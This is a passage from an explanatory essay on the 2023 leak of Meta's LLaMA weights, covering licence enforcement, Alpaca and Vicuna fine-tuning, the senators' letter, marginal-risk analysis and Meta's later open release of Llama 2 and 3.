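The answer would change Meta's legal position. If the researchers used the original LLaMA, either Meta had approved one of them or they had a leaked copy, in which case they may never have agreed to any terms. If they downloaded Llama 2 from Meta's official page, they would have had to accept its terms. But Henderson and Lemley point out that people often re-upload open-weight models elsewhere with the licence changed or missing, so even a Llama 2 user may not have accepted any terms.

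Another case in the same Reuters report doesn't have this problem. Two researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state-owned company that the US government has linked to the Chinese army, described using Llama 2 to train strategies for airborne electronic warfare. Meta's policy for that model banned military use. But even a valid contract wouldn't have helped much, because Meta would have had to persuade a Chinese court to enforce a US company's terms against a Chinese defence manufacturer.

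An application form might not have stopped the ChatBIT researchers either. Meta could have turned down an applicant from the Academy of Military Science, but the other researchers worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology and Minzu University, and might have had the academic email addresses and publications that Meta looked for when reviewing requests for OPT-175B. RSIS (2025), an international affairs school in Singapore, noted that people can modify such models for other purposes once a company has released them. Even a few approved copies would carry much the same risk.

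ChatBIT may be an unfair test of use restrictions, because a foreign army is an especially hard target. Sexual images made with AI without the subject's consent are an easier target. The licences for Stable Diffusion and similar image generators ban uses of this kind, and some of the people who ran websites for making such images were within reach of US courts. Yet Henderson and Lemley found no case in which a developer had sued over it. In August 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney sued several of these websites under California's law on unfair business practices.

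Henderson and Lemley conclude that legislators should decide which uses of AI to ban, instead of leaving this to companies' terms. Henderson and Lemley (2025), a later version of the article, repeats this but concedes that developers would have even fewer tools against misuse if courts refused to enforce their terms. A law would apply to people who got the model from a torrent as well as to those who filled in Meta's form. It would still do little about ChatBIT, whose developers were working for the Chinese state.

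## What did people do with the leaked weights, and what harm followed?

On 10 March 2023, about a week after the torrent appeared, Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Sofia, released *llama.cpp*, a free program that runs LLaMA on an ordinary processor. He wrote in its first instructions that he had "hacked" it "in an evening" and had no idea whether it worked correctly.

Gerganov wanted to run LLaMA on a MacBook by storing each weight in 4 bits. The 7B model came to about 4 GB, and his Mac generated about 18 tokens a second. The text usually started coherently but got much worse after 30 or 40 tokens. He hadn't measured how much the 4-bit storage reduced quality, and he suspected mistakes in his code for splitting text into tokens.

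Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, had the 7B model running on his laptop the same night and the 13B model, at just under 8 GB, the next morning. The laptop was fast enough to use, and he wrote in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* (2023) that he had expected to wait a few more years for this. Someone else ran the 7B model on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer, with 4 GB of memory, but at ten seconds per token, or 17 minutes for a 100-token answer, it was too slow to be practical. A Pixel 6 phone took 26 seconds per token on 13 March, and by the next day someone had an older Pixel 5 writing one token per second, as Willison recorded in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* (2023).

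Gerganov's program did not include Meta's weights. Users had to find the weights themselves and put them in a folder, and the program did not check where they came from. People later used the program for many other models. In February 2026 its founding team joined Hugging Face (Willison, 2026, *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*).

### Turning LLaMA into a chatbot

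LLaMA was a base model, and most people found it awkward to use. Someone who wanted a poem about pandas had to write "Here is a poem about pandas:" and let the model continue the text. The usual remedy was to fine-tune the model on thousands of instructions paired with good answers, which companies paid people to write.

On 13 March a group at Stanford University announced a much cheaper way. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, had an OpenAI model write the examples:

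1. They started with 175 instructions and answers that people had written for an earlier project.
2. They put a few of these, picked at random, into a prompt that asked OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to write more tasks of the same kind, with answers.
3. They repeated this until they had 52,000 different examples.
4. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the examples, which took three hours on eight A100 GPUs.

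The examples cost less than $500, about a cent each, and the fine-tuning cost less than $100. Five of the student authors then compared Alpaca's answers with text-davinci-003's without knowing which model had written which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89.

That result is weaker evidence than it seems. With 179 comparisons, a true win rate anywhere from about 43% to 58% could easily have produced it. The judges had also built the model, and they tested only single requests, not longer conversations. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that the test was small and listed faults they had noticed, such as Alpaca naming Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which it has not been since 1974.

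The group put a demo online so that people could find more faults. The demo blocked harmful text with an OpenAI filter and added a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that lets others detect a model's writing with some probability. The group soon took it down, citing hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters". The researchers had already recognised that anyone who had the weights or trained their own version could get around both protections.

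Stanford's Alpaca team published the 52,000 training examples and the code but held back the weights while they asked Meta for guidance. They also banned commercial use, for three reasons: LLaMA's licence was non-commercial, OpenAI's terms forbade using its models' output to develop competing models, and they hadn't built adequate safety measures. Although OpenAI had kept its model's weights on its own servers, the team could still copy some of the model's behaviour by paying for its answers.

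Vicuna followed on 30 March, from developers at five universities, including Berkeley and Stanford, who worked under the name LMSYS. They fine-tuned LLaMA-13B for a day on eight A100s, using about 70,000 real conversations instead of machine-written exercises. The conversations came from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT. Renting spare cloud capacity that the provider could reclaim at any time cut the cost from about $1,000 to $300, according to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023).

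LMSYS claimed that Vicuna had more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality. The team had GPT-4 (OpenAI's newest model at the time) write 80 questions in eight categories, showed it pairs of answers from different chatbots, and had it mark each answer out of ten.

| Vicuna's opponent | Opponent's total | Vicuna's total |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 |
| Bard (Google's chatbot) | 664 | 655.5 |
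| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 |

The claim comes from the last row, where Vicuna's 638 points are 92% of ChatGPT's 693. But in the first row LLaMA-13B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, got 74% of Vicuna's total, so a model could evidently be much worse than its rival and still get most of the points. Vicuna's score also changed with its opponent. It got 704 points against Alpaca and 638 against ChatGPT, a difference of 66, which is larger than the 55-point gap between Vicuna and ChatGPT. LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and warned that GPT-4 was not very good at judging maths and code.

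A Berkeley group ran a more careful test. Most of its members had recently worked on Koala, another chatbot made from LLaMA. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens, mostly conversations with ChatGPT. About 70 paid raters then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, again without knowing which was which. They judged about 70% of the best model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

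On benchmarks of exam questions, factual questions and programming problems, however, the models fine-tuned on general conversations did no better than the original LLaMA, and sometimes did worse. The researchers concluded that the models had learned ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge. In one example, ChatGPT and a fine-tuned model explained how one machine-learning method improves on another. Both answers had an opening paragraph, a list and a summary, but ChatGPT's was mostly right and the fine-tuned model's was completely wrong.

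Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA on one narrow kind of task, using about 6,000 factual questions that ChatGPT had written and answered. LLaMA's score on questions of that kind quickly approached ChatGPT's.

These benchmarks may be a little unfair to Alpaca and Vicuna. Two of the three include worked examples in the prompt, which show the original LLaMA what sort of answer to give. Ordinary users don't write prompts like that, so a model that follows their instructions is a real improvement for them, even if it has no new knowledge. Still, the results make the 90% figure hard to believe.

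Anyone with a few hundred dollars could fine-tune LLaMA to act as a chatbot, but they depended on Meta's weights, which took far more computing to produce. Fine-tuning Alpaca took 24 GPU-hours, whereas training LLaMA-7B had taken Meta 82,000, about 3,400 times as many. At $4 per GPU-hour, roughly what Stanford paid, Meta's training run would have cost about $330,000.

### Weight deltas

The academics who built the fine-tuned models had a problem sharing them. Fine-tuning changes each of LLaMA's weights only slightly, so posting the full weights would have given anyone a working model very close to Meta's without an application. Meta had given permission only to individual approved researchers, and the developers took the cautious view that they could not pass its weights to the public.

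They published the difference instead, called a weight delta:

delta = derivative's weight − original weight

Here is how it works with three invented weights:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaMA | 0.50 | −1.20 | 0.80 |
| Derivative model | 0.53 | −1.21 | 0.78 |
| Delta (published) | 0.03 | −0.01 | −0.02 |

Anyone with the original weights can recover the derivative by adding the delta to each weight, so a first weight of 0.50 with a delta of 0.03 becomes 0.53. Someone with only the delta knows that the first weight rose by 0.03 but not its original value, and can't use the delta alone to generate coherent text.

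Stanford's *weight diff* script subtracts LLaMA's weights from all of Alpaca's. The group later posted the result on Hugging Face under a non-commercial licence, with instructions for rebuilding the model (tatsu-lab's *Stanford Alpaca-7B*). LMSYS did the same for Vicuna to comply with LLaMA's licence, according to its documentation for FastChat, the software that came with Vicuna. Rebuilding the 13B Vicuna model required about 60 GB of ordinary memory, or less than 16 GB with a slower method.

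Releasing deltas let developers comply with Meta's terms, but it couldn't make users comply, because adding a delta to a leaked copy of LLaMA works equally well. *How to Prepare Vicuna Weight*, a guide written for a project that used Vicuna, explains that LLaMA's rules forbade distributing the weights, then tells readers to get the original weights by following Hugging Face's instructions "or from the Internet".

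Starting with version 1.3 of Vicuna, released on 22 June 2023, LMSYS published the complete weights instead of deltas, although that version was still based on the first LLaMA. The documentation doesn't give a reason for the change.

### Which work depended on the leak?

The two best-known LLaMA derivatives, from Stanford and LMSYS, probably didn't need the leaked weights. Meta had invited university researchers to apply for access, and both teams acted as if they had agreed to the licence. Stanford consulted Meta before releasing weights, and LMSYS told visitors to its demo that LLaMA's licence applied. But neither team said in its announcement how it got its copy.

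The evidence about hobbyists is weaker. Willison described the torrent and wrote that the model was now "in the wild", but did not say which copy he had used. It's unlikely that everyone who ran LLaMA on a phone or a Raspberry Pi in those first days had Meta's approval. Gerganov could have written the program they used with an approved copy, but without the leak far fewer people could have run it.

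Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer who used 4chan, turned the 13B model into a chatbot on the messaging service Discord. Users nicknamed it BasedGPT and got it to write hate speech. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Ortega said he had downloaded LLaMA legitimately. If so, one of the first reported cases of offensive output came from a copy that Meta's request form was supposed to control. The only evidence that he downloaded it legitimately is his own claim, which he had an obvious reason to make.

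The leak mattered mainly because it let more people take part. Even without it, approved researchers would have produced fine-tuned models and more efficient ways to run them. The public could have read about these models and used their demos, but couldn't have run them.

### Replacing LLaMA

LLaMA's licence still prohibited commercial use. Willison predicted on 11 March that unless Meta relaxed its terms, LLaMA would end up mainly as proof that a language model could run on consumer hardware, and that developers would race to release a fully open one.

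Meta had trained LLaMA only on public data and named the sources in its paper. This made it easier for others to collect similar text and train a new model, with its own weights, that Meta's licence did not cover. VentureBeat reported in June that Together, a US company, was running a project called RedPajama that replicated the dataset to build open models. Training a model cost more than replicating the data.

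Other developers trained their own models without copying Meta's training method. By early June the Technology Innovation Institute, a research body backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates, had released Falcon, with 40 billion weights. Christopher Manning, the director of the Stanford AI Lab, thought Falcon was even better than LLaMA, and concluded that releasing LLaMA hadn't much affected how fast such models spread.

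He may have been right about the long run. But RedPajama's developers followed Meta's published recipe, so LLaMA influenced at least some of the models that replaced it. In the three months between the torrent and Falcon's release, people who wanted a model of that quality on their own computers had few other options.

### The warnings

gHacks' *Brace for impact* reported that Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, responded to the leak by warning people to expect lots of personalised spam and phishing (tricking someone into giving up a password or money). Willison was enthusiastic about the technology but worried about spam, automated romance scams, hate speech, disinformation and automated radicalisation. He pointed out that companies such as OpenAI had provided a thin layer of defence by controlling how people used their models. Those controls don't apply to a model on someone's own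 laptop.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubted that the leak would bring a wave of disinformation. In *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, published in AI as Normal Technology ten days after Meta announced LLaMA, they noted that slightly weaker models had been free to download for years, and that they knew of no documented case of anyone using one to harm people, apart from a research study. There were many reports of students cheating and websites publishing error-filled machine-written articles, but they classed these uses as non-malicious because the people responsible wanted to save time or make money. They also thought such uses didn't depend on open models, since OpenAI can't train ChatGPT to refuse every request for an essay.

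Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argued that the hard part for a fraudster or propagandist is reaching the few people who will fall for a lie, since lies are already easy to produce. They first supported this with a well-known paper's argument that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. They later added an objection from Jenna Burrell, who had done years of field research on scams in Nigeria and found that scammers' stories had become more plausible over time. Her finding weakens the supporting example more than the main point.

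They also proposed that if there were still no reports of malicious use a few months after the leak, people should reconsider how dangerous these models were.

The test is reasonable, but it's weaker for LLaMA than for a model behind an API. OpenAI can search its records for customers who write scam emails, but nobody keeps such records for a copy on a private computer. A scam victim can't tell which model wrote the message, or whether a model wrote it at all. Narayanan answered a similar question from a colleague by arguing that software can detect machine-written text fairly well in large quantities. Even if that's true, detection doesn't identify LLaMA as the source.

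### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023, three months after the leak, US senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about it. They wrote on behalf of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023). They acknowledged that open models help outsiders to find faults and keep a few companies from dominating AI, but argued that at this stage a developer could respond to abuse more effectively if it kept control of its model.

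Most of their letter was about LLaMA's lack of restrictions. In one of their examples, ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son who needs money to get out of trouble, but LLaMA wrote it. LLaMA also produced answers involving self-harm, crime and antisemitism. They said that people had already used it to generate profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and that Stanford had withdrawn Alpaca's demo because it gave incorrect and troubling answers.

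This is weak evidence of harm. LLaMA was a base model, so its failure to refuse a request was predictable, and a fraudster can write a short begging note without help. Deceiving people on Tinder is unpleasant but much less serious than cybercrime. Stanford said it closed the Alpaca demo because of costs and weak filters, and the demo was meant partly to expose failures. The worst abuses in the letter involved other systems. People had used Stable Diffusion to make fake pornographic images of real women, and ChatGPT for phishing, malware and obscene content involving children. ChatGPT was a closed model, so its misuse doesn't show that open weights were the problem.

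The senators' criticism of Meta's preparation was better supported. They wrote that Meta appeared to have failed to conduct "any meaningful risk assessment" before the release, even though it should have known that the model would spread. Meta had measured LLaMA's bias, they acknowledged, but it had published few details about preventing abuse and far less documentation than OpenAI had for GPT-4. Anyone who had estimated the chance of a leak among thousands of recipients would have concluded that it was likely. Meta could have assessed the consequences of a leak even if it believed that the benefits of the release justified the risk.

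Blumenthal and Hawley asked for answers by 15 June. Among other things, they wanted to know:

- what risk assessment Meta had done on the model reaching people it hadn't authorised;
- how many researchers Meta had approved, and how it had selected and vetted them;
- what technical and administrative safeguards it had used against a leak;
- whether it had tracked misuse, including fraud and spam aimed at users of its own platforms;
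- whether it had considered an API or a "sandbox" (a restricted environment on Meta's computers where researchers could run the model), and when it thought full access was necessary;
- whether it had a policy on which models were too capable to release.

The question about fraud on Meta's platforms was the most useful for measuring harm. Meta runs Facebook and Instagram, where scammers look for victims, so it was better placed than almost anyone to notice a change in fraud after March 2023. The question about a sandbox addressed the basic choice behind a gated release, which is whether to hand out the weights at all. Much of the research on OPT could have been done without them being handed out.

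Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat. At a company meeting that week, he reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science in AI research, but this didn't address the questions about vetting or risk assessment.

### The answers from defenders of open release

Several people in the AI industry told VentureBeat that the letter threatened open-source AI in general. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a form of intimidation, in which lawmakers press companies to change course without passing a law. Others suspected that OpenAI stood to gain, since its chief executive had testified to the same subcommittee three weeks earlier and supported a new regulator. They offered no evidence that the company was involved in the letter.

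Manning accepted that people could use LLaMA for disinformation or spam, but he didn't consider its release an unacceptable risk, because the models were smaller and less capable than the largest ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He also thought it often better to regulate what people do with a technology than who can have it.

His comparison relied partly on the number of weights, which LLaMA-13B's results against GPT-3 had already shown to be a poor guide to capability. His conclusion still holds, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 were more capable than anything made from LLaMA, and anyone could open an account, although OpenAI could close it.

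Vipul Ved Prakash, the chief executive of Together, insisted that spammers wouldn't use LLaMA because they had much cheaper ways to produce messages. He had a commercial interest in open models, but he also knew about spam, having earlier helped to build a widely used anti-spam system. His point is convincing for bulk spam, where the sender posts the same advertisement to millions of addresses. It doesn't quite address Ladish's worry about personalised messages. These used to require somebody to read about each victim and write to them individually, and a language model could make that work much cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor, though generally sceptical, thought that personalised conversation was probably the biggest threat from language models in both fraud and disinformation.

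### How much did LLaMA add to the risk?

Much of this disagreement comes from people comparing LLaMA with different things. Blumenthal and Hawley mostly listed what the model could do, while Manning and Prakash asked what it let people do that they couldn't do already. That second quantity is the marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Suppose criminals run 1,000 successful scams a month without a new model and 1,020 with it. The model's marginal risk is 20 scams a month, even if criminals use it in 500 of the 1,020. Counting all 500 would badly overstate its effect, since most would have happened anyway.

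Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, developed this idea into a way of assessing open-weight models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps, which could apply to LLaMA and phishing roughly as follows:

1. **Specify the threat.** A fraudster uses a fine-tuned LLaMA to write personal emails that get people to send money or passwords.
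2. **Assess the existing risk.** Fraudsters already wrote these emails themselves, and some already used ChatGPT. For LLaMA in particular, the comparison should also include older models that anyone could download, such as GPT-NeoX-20B and OPT-66B.
3. **Assess the existing defences.** Email providers filter suspicious messages, banks check unusual payments and many people have learned to be wary. These defences work to some extent whoever wrote the email.
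4. **Look for evidence of extra risk.** LLaMA was better than the older downloadable models and would run on a laptop. It had no trained refusals, and nobody could cut off a user. These are real advantages for a fraudster, but the senators cited no fraud committed with it.
5. **Ask how hard the extra risk is to defend against.** Filters can learn to recognise a message that goes to a million people. A long conversation written for one person is harder to catch, and Meta couldn't correct or withdraw the copies.
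6. **State the uncertainty.** Private use leaves no records, so a lack of reported cases is only moderate evidence that little happened.

LLaMA probably added little to phishing in 2023, mainly because fraudsters had decent alternatives and writing was not their main difficulty. People who wanted a chatbot that would write abuse on demand gained more, because ChatGPT tried to refuse such requests and BasedGPT did not. Researchers also adapted a Llama model for military use in ChatBIT, a chatbot linked to the Chinese army, but this doesn't show that it worked well or that they couldn't have used another model.

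A year after the leak, Kapoor and colleagues still found the research too weak to measure the marginal risk of open models for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. They suggested that researchers often disagreed because each had examined only some of the steps in their six-step risk assessment. Similarly, Ladish had described a threat, while Prakash had pointed to the cheap methods that spammers already had.

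One weakness of the test is that its answer depends on the starting point. If developers compare each new model only with the best one already available, every release may look like a small step, even when the steps add up to a large change. Manning's remark about Falcon is an example. Falcon added little compared with LLaMA, which anyone could get by then, but a good deal more compared with the models that the public could download in January 2023, and part of that difference came from the leak.

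## How did Meta release its models after the leak?

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, four and a half months after LLaMA's weights appeared on 4chan. People still had to fill in a form to download the weights, but anyone who accepted the terms could have them, and businesses could use them for free.

Meta assessed applicants for OPT-175B and LLaMA before deciding whether to grant access. With Llama 2, it used the request form only to record that someone had agreed to the licence. It no longer judged who applicants were or what they wanted the model for, and the number of requests would have made that difficult anyway. *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2* (Al-Dahle, 2023) reported more than 150,000 download requests in the first week. That is over 21,000 a day, about 30 times the average rate for the first LLaMA. At five minutes each, one person working full time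 would have needed about six years to read them.

Meta still had a reason to keep the form. It had no contract with most people who held a leaked copy of LLaMA, but everyone who downloaded Llama 2 from Meta had accepted its terms, so Meta could at least bring a contract claim against those who broke them. That claim faced the same legal doubts as the one against LLaMA's leaker, and it didn't cover people who got their copy from someone else.

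Some customers could use Llama 2 without downloading the weights, because Microsoft and Amazon both offered it on their cloud services at launch. Meta gave the model away but would also sell it as a paid service through cloud companies, according to Axios' *Meta releases latest AI model for commercial use*.

### What the licence still restricted

Under an unusual term in the licence, any company with more than 700 million monthly users in June 2023, the month before the release, had to ask Meta for a separate licence. Robison (2023), in *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, listed some of the companies this might affect. Snapchat had reached 750 million users that year, forecasters expected TikTok to reach 834.3 million, and WeChat had reached 700 million in 2016. Rajesh Kandaswamy, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, thought Meta wanted to stop large competitors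 from benefiting from its work.

Nathan Lambert, then a researcher at Hugging Face, said it would be exciting to see AI products grow large enough for the limit to matter. But as Robison described the clause, growth after June 2023 didn't count, so a start-up that later reached a billion users wouldn't have needed permission. Meta seems to have been worried about companies that were already huge. It still reviewed some applicants case by case, but they were now giant technology companies instead of doctoral students.

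Meta also banned users from using Llama 2 to improve any other large language model. Stanford had built Alpaca despite a similar OpenAI rule, and Meta would have found its ban hard to enforce. When senators asked Yann LeCun about labelling AI-generated material two months later, he said there was no easy way to hide a watermark in text. If a rival trained a model on Llama 2's answers, Meta would probably have needed a confession or a leaked document to prove it.

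Llama 2's acceptable use policy banned using the model to break the law or to harass, mislead or defraud people. As with LLaMA, Meta could not see what people did with the model on their own computers.

Meta called the release open source, although its licence required some companies to ask permission, which doesn't fit the usual definition. *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024) reported that the Open Source Initiative, which coined the term, eventually accused Meta of confusing users and "polluting" the vocabulary. Google and Microsoft had by then switched to "open weights". Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, compared the critics to people who insist that only vinyl records count as good music, and said that only a handful of scientific and low-performing models would meet their definition. He may be right about that, but it is a reason to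 use a different term for the other models.

### The safety tests

Meta released Llama 2 as a base model and in versions fine-tuned for conversation. It said that its staff and outside testers had red-teamed the conversational versions (tried to provoke bad behaviour from them), and that it had used the findings for further fine-tuning. It also published a list of the model's known problems and a guide for developers.

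LeCun gave more detail to the US Senate's intelligence committee on 19 September 2023. In the transcript, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Open Hearing* (2024), he described the process as follows:

- Meta removed the most toxic and controversial material from the training data.
- A group separate from the one that built the model spent thousands of hours trying to make it produce dangerous or toxic content.
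- Hackers at the DEF CON security conference tried to break it.
- Meta fine-tuned the model to correct the faults.
- It set up a bug bounty, a scheme that rewards people for reporting weaknesses.

The DEF CON test can't have informed the decision to release the model, because the conference took place in August 2023, after the release. Even without it, Meta had done far more testing than it had reported doing for LLaMA. Meta also had a recent example of what to look for. Alpaca, which was built on LLaMA, gave a Stanford researcher who was testing it instructions for disposing of a dead body without getting caught, according to a New York Times article republished by the NZ Herald.

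The red-teaming left a large gap because it covered the conversational versions but not the base model, which Meta published alongside them. Anyone who wanted a model without trained refusals could download the base model, and people could also fine-tune the refusals out of the conversational versions. Cleaning the training data would have affected both kinds of model, though it's hard to say by how much. LeCun told the committee that Meta had fixed "whatever was bad", which is too strong, since testers can only report the faults they find.

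Meta also argued that opening the model made it safer, because thousands of developers would find problems that its own staff had missed. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, thought open-sourcing AI was unwise and predicted that this would be "completely obvious to everyone" within a few years, according to Fortune (2023).

Meta's argument is stronger for ordinary software, where most users install the corrected version, than for model weights. A fraudster who is satisfied with the old Llama 2 has no reason to replace it with a safer version.

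Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, told the senators at the same hearing that he thought open release suited basic infrastructure better than specific powerful models. For those models he preferred an API, and he cited ChatGPT, which developers in China couldn't use. He also brought up an idea from his former colleague Toby Shevlane, that a company could save copies of a model at several points during training and let outside researchers study how its abilities developed. The researchers could then raise concerns before the weights were public, when the company could still act on them.

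### Did the leak cause the change?

LeCun has given the leak some of the credit. He told Goldman that he and other leaders were surprised by the demand for the leaked model. People sent messages to Mark Zuckerberg, chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth and LeCun, and some told them that the technology could "create an entire industry, like a new internet".

Meta's leaders then held weekly calls about whether to open the next version. Some executives asked how Meta could charge for a product that customers were used to getting for free, and what would happen legally if someone used the model for a hacking spree. LeCun and Joelle Pineau argued that an open model would improve faster and at lower cost. By midsummer Zuckerberg had decided to open it. LeCun remembered him saying, "Okay, we're just going to do it."

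The request form alone would probably not have produced the same evidence. Meta had offered LLaMA only to researchers who promised not to use it commercially, so Meta could learn little from their requests for access about how businesses would use it. Once the weights were public, developers of all kinds could try the model and tell Meta what they wanted.

The leak also showed that Meta's gate didn't work. Clegg said it "felt a bit like Swiss cheese". The New York Times (2023) reported that Meta had released LLaMA to 4,000 researchers outside the company. If each of them had a 0.1% chance of leaking the files, the chance of at least one leak was about 98%. The 4,000 may not all have had the files by early March, but another release on the same scale would have carried a similar risk.

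The leak doesn't explain why Meta became more open, however. Llama 2 was a new model with new weights, and Meta could have kept it on its own servers. Other companies were moving that way. Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, said that spring that his company wanted "to think more carefully" about publishing details or code, because of the potential for misuse. The leak gave Meta a reason to stop vetting applicants, but Meta could have done that either by releasing its weights more openly or by withholding them.

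### What Meta wanted before the leak

Some people at Meta had favoured an open release all along. When Zuckerberg recruited LeCun in 2013, LeCun first asked whether the company would publish its work. According to The New York Times, the researchers in Paris who built LLaMA, then called Genesis, wanted to release it as open source. Meta's legal and policy teams objected, reminding Zuckerberg of the criticism the company had faced over hate speech and misinformation after the 2016 US election. Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, warned him that an open approach could attract regulators already scrutinising Meta.

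The application form seems to have been a compromise between the two groups. If so, the leak both weakened and strengthened the lawyers' position. LLaMA was circulating freely with little evidence that it had caused serious harm, but two senators had written to Zuckerberg to complain about it, which was roughly the kind of attention Newstead had predicted. Zuckerberg still released Llama 2 openly six weeks after their letter.

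Meta also had a commercial motive for openness before LLaMA came out. In January 2023, about six weeks after ChatGPT launched, LeCun warned Zuckerberg that AI could make Facebook and Instagram extinct. He had long argued that if Meta published its code, outside developers would help it improve its technology much faster and catch up. That evening Zuckerberg told him he was probably right.

The licence for Llama 2 fits this explanation well. Its limit of 700 million users makes plenty of sense as a way to withhold help from competitors but little sense as a safety measure, since large companies are easier to hold responsible than anonymous individuals. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Robison that giving away a capable model would make it harder for Google or OpenAI to compete on price. He also said businesses would no longer need "to hunt down illicit models",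 which suggests he saw Llama 2 partly as a legal replacement for the leaked LLaMA.

Zuckerberg gave similar reasons in a July 2024 letter. He wrote that openly releasing Llama didn't undercut Meta's revenue as it would for companies that sell access to their models. He also wanted to prevent competitors from restricting what Meta built, as Apple and Google had long been able to do because people get Meta's apps through their app stores. On an earnings call later that year, he called the open approach "good business".

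Zuckerberg made these statements a year or more after the decision, when Llama was already popular, so they may make his thinking at the time seem clearer than it was. His interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, from before Llama 2 came out, is more useful. He wouldn't say whether the model would be open, but he described the discussion inside Meta as mainly about the "how", according to The Decoder. That suggests few people at the top were still arguing for a closed model by then, which conflicts a little with the account in Goldman, where Zuckerberg had to break a deadlock.

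### LeCun's version for the Senate

LeCun gave the senators a third account, in which the form was a planned first step. Asked how Meta decided whether a model was fit to release, he said that it had vetted the people who downloaded LLaMA and limited access to academics and other researchers, to find out how people would use the model. He also said that other developers had been releasing open language models for three years and that "the harm has not materialized so far".

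This account sounds like OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2. It leaves out the leak, and it doesn't match what Meta said in February 2023, when the company presented the request form as protection against misuse and LeCun attributed it to the abuse Meta had received over an earlier model. Meta had hoped to learn from a selected group, but within a week it could not control who used LLaMA. It probably learned more about the model's uses from people it had never vetted than from the group it selected.

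In his written statement, *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, LeCun (2023) argued that shared models let more people find faults, give smaller organisations tools they couldn't build, and create a common standard as the early internet did. He also thought that if the United States opened its current models, it could improve them faster than its adversaries could make use of them. He added that not every model can or should be open. Meta could have made all these arguments even if LLaMA had never leaked. LeCun was speaking for the company to a committee that included sceptics, so he had good reason to make the policy sound deliberate.

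### Weighing the explanations

Competition and the researchers' preference for openness both existed in February 2023, when Meta chose to vet applicants, so they can't by themselves explain why it chose differently in July. The leak may have contributed, because it revealed demand for the model and showed that vetting had failed. Two other possible causes are OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March, which left Meta further behind, and the months of safety work on Llama 2, which answered some of the lawyers' objections.

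The leak probably affected the timing and terms of Llama 2 more than Meta's general move toward openness. Without the leak, Meta might have kept vetting researchers for another version or taken longer to allow commercial use. But its chief AI scientist was pushing for openness, its main business didn't depend on selling models, and it needed a way to catch up, so it seems unlikely that Meta would have kept a research-only licence for very long.

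The evidence isn't good enough to be confident about the leak's influence. LeCun is the main source for it, and he had wanted an open release from the start, so an account in which users persuaded Meta suits him. The New York Times relied largely on unnamed people, who may have had their own reasons for describing the lawyers as they did.

### From Llama 3 to Muse

Meta kept to the new approach with its next models. It released Llama 3 on 18 April 2024 (Goldman, 2024, *As Meta debuts its Llama 3 model*). In July it added Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion weights and matched or beat the best closed models on several benchmarks.

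At 16 bits per weight, that version takes about 810 GB, more than twice as much as OPT-175B. Storing the weights alone takes eleven A100 GPUs, so most of the public could download the model but not run it. Hardware limited access to the largest models, as it had in 2022, but this time Meta didn't screen the people who could afford the hardware.

Meta also loosened the licence. In Sequoia Capital's *Meta's Joe Spisak on Llama 3.1 405B*, Spisak, who worked on Llama at Meta, said the company had changed the terms "so you can actually use our data". He seems to have meant that developers could now use the model's output to train other models, which the Llama 2 licence had forbidden. That would make it easier to train small models on the output of the 405B model, which few people could run.

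By November 2024, people had downloaded Llama models more than 600 million times. Lambert, who had moved to the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that over 90% of the open models in use came from Llama. The benefit to Meta was less obvious. It expected to spend up to $40 billion on capital investment that year, and Abhishek Nagaraj, a business professor at Berkeley, said that giving Llama away was "hard to justify" on purely economic grounds. Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, thought Zuckerberg was giving the technology away to stop one or two companies from controlling all access to AI. Databricks had an interest in the strategy because it offered Llama models to its own customers, but Wendell's explanation fits Zuckerberg's complaints about app stores.

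Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook with Zuckerberg and later became a major funder of AI safety work, told Goldman that he wasn't against open models but didn't think it appropriate "to keep releasing ever more powerful versions". Meta was then training Llama 4 on more than 100,000 GPUs.

The commitment later weakened, at least in private. Meta executives discussed using closed models from competitors such as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *In pursuit of godlike technology, Mark Zuckerberg amps up the AI race*. A spokesperson said the company remained "fully committed to developing Llama" and planned several more releases that year, but developing Llama doesn't necessarily mean publishing its weights.

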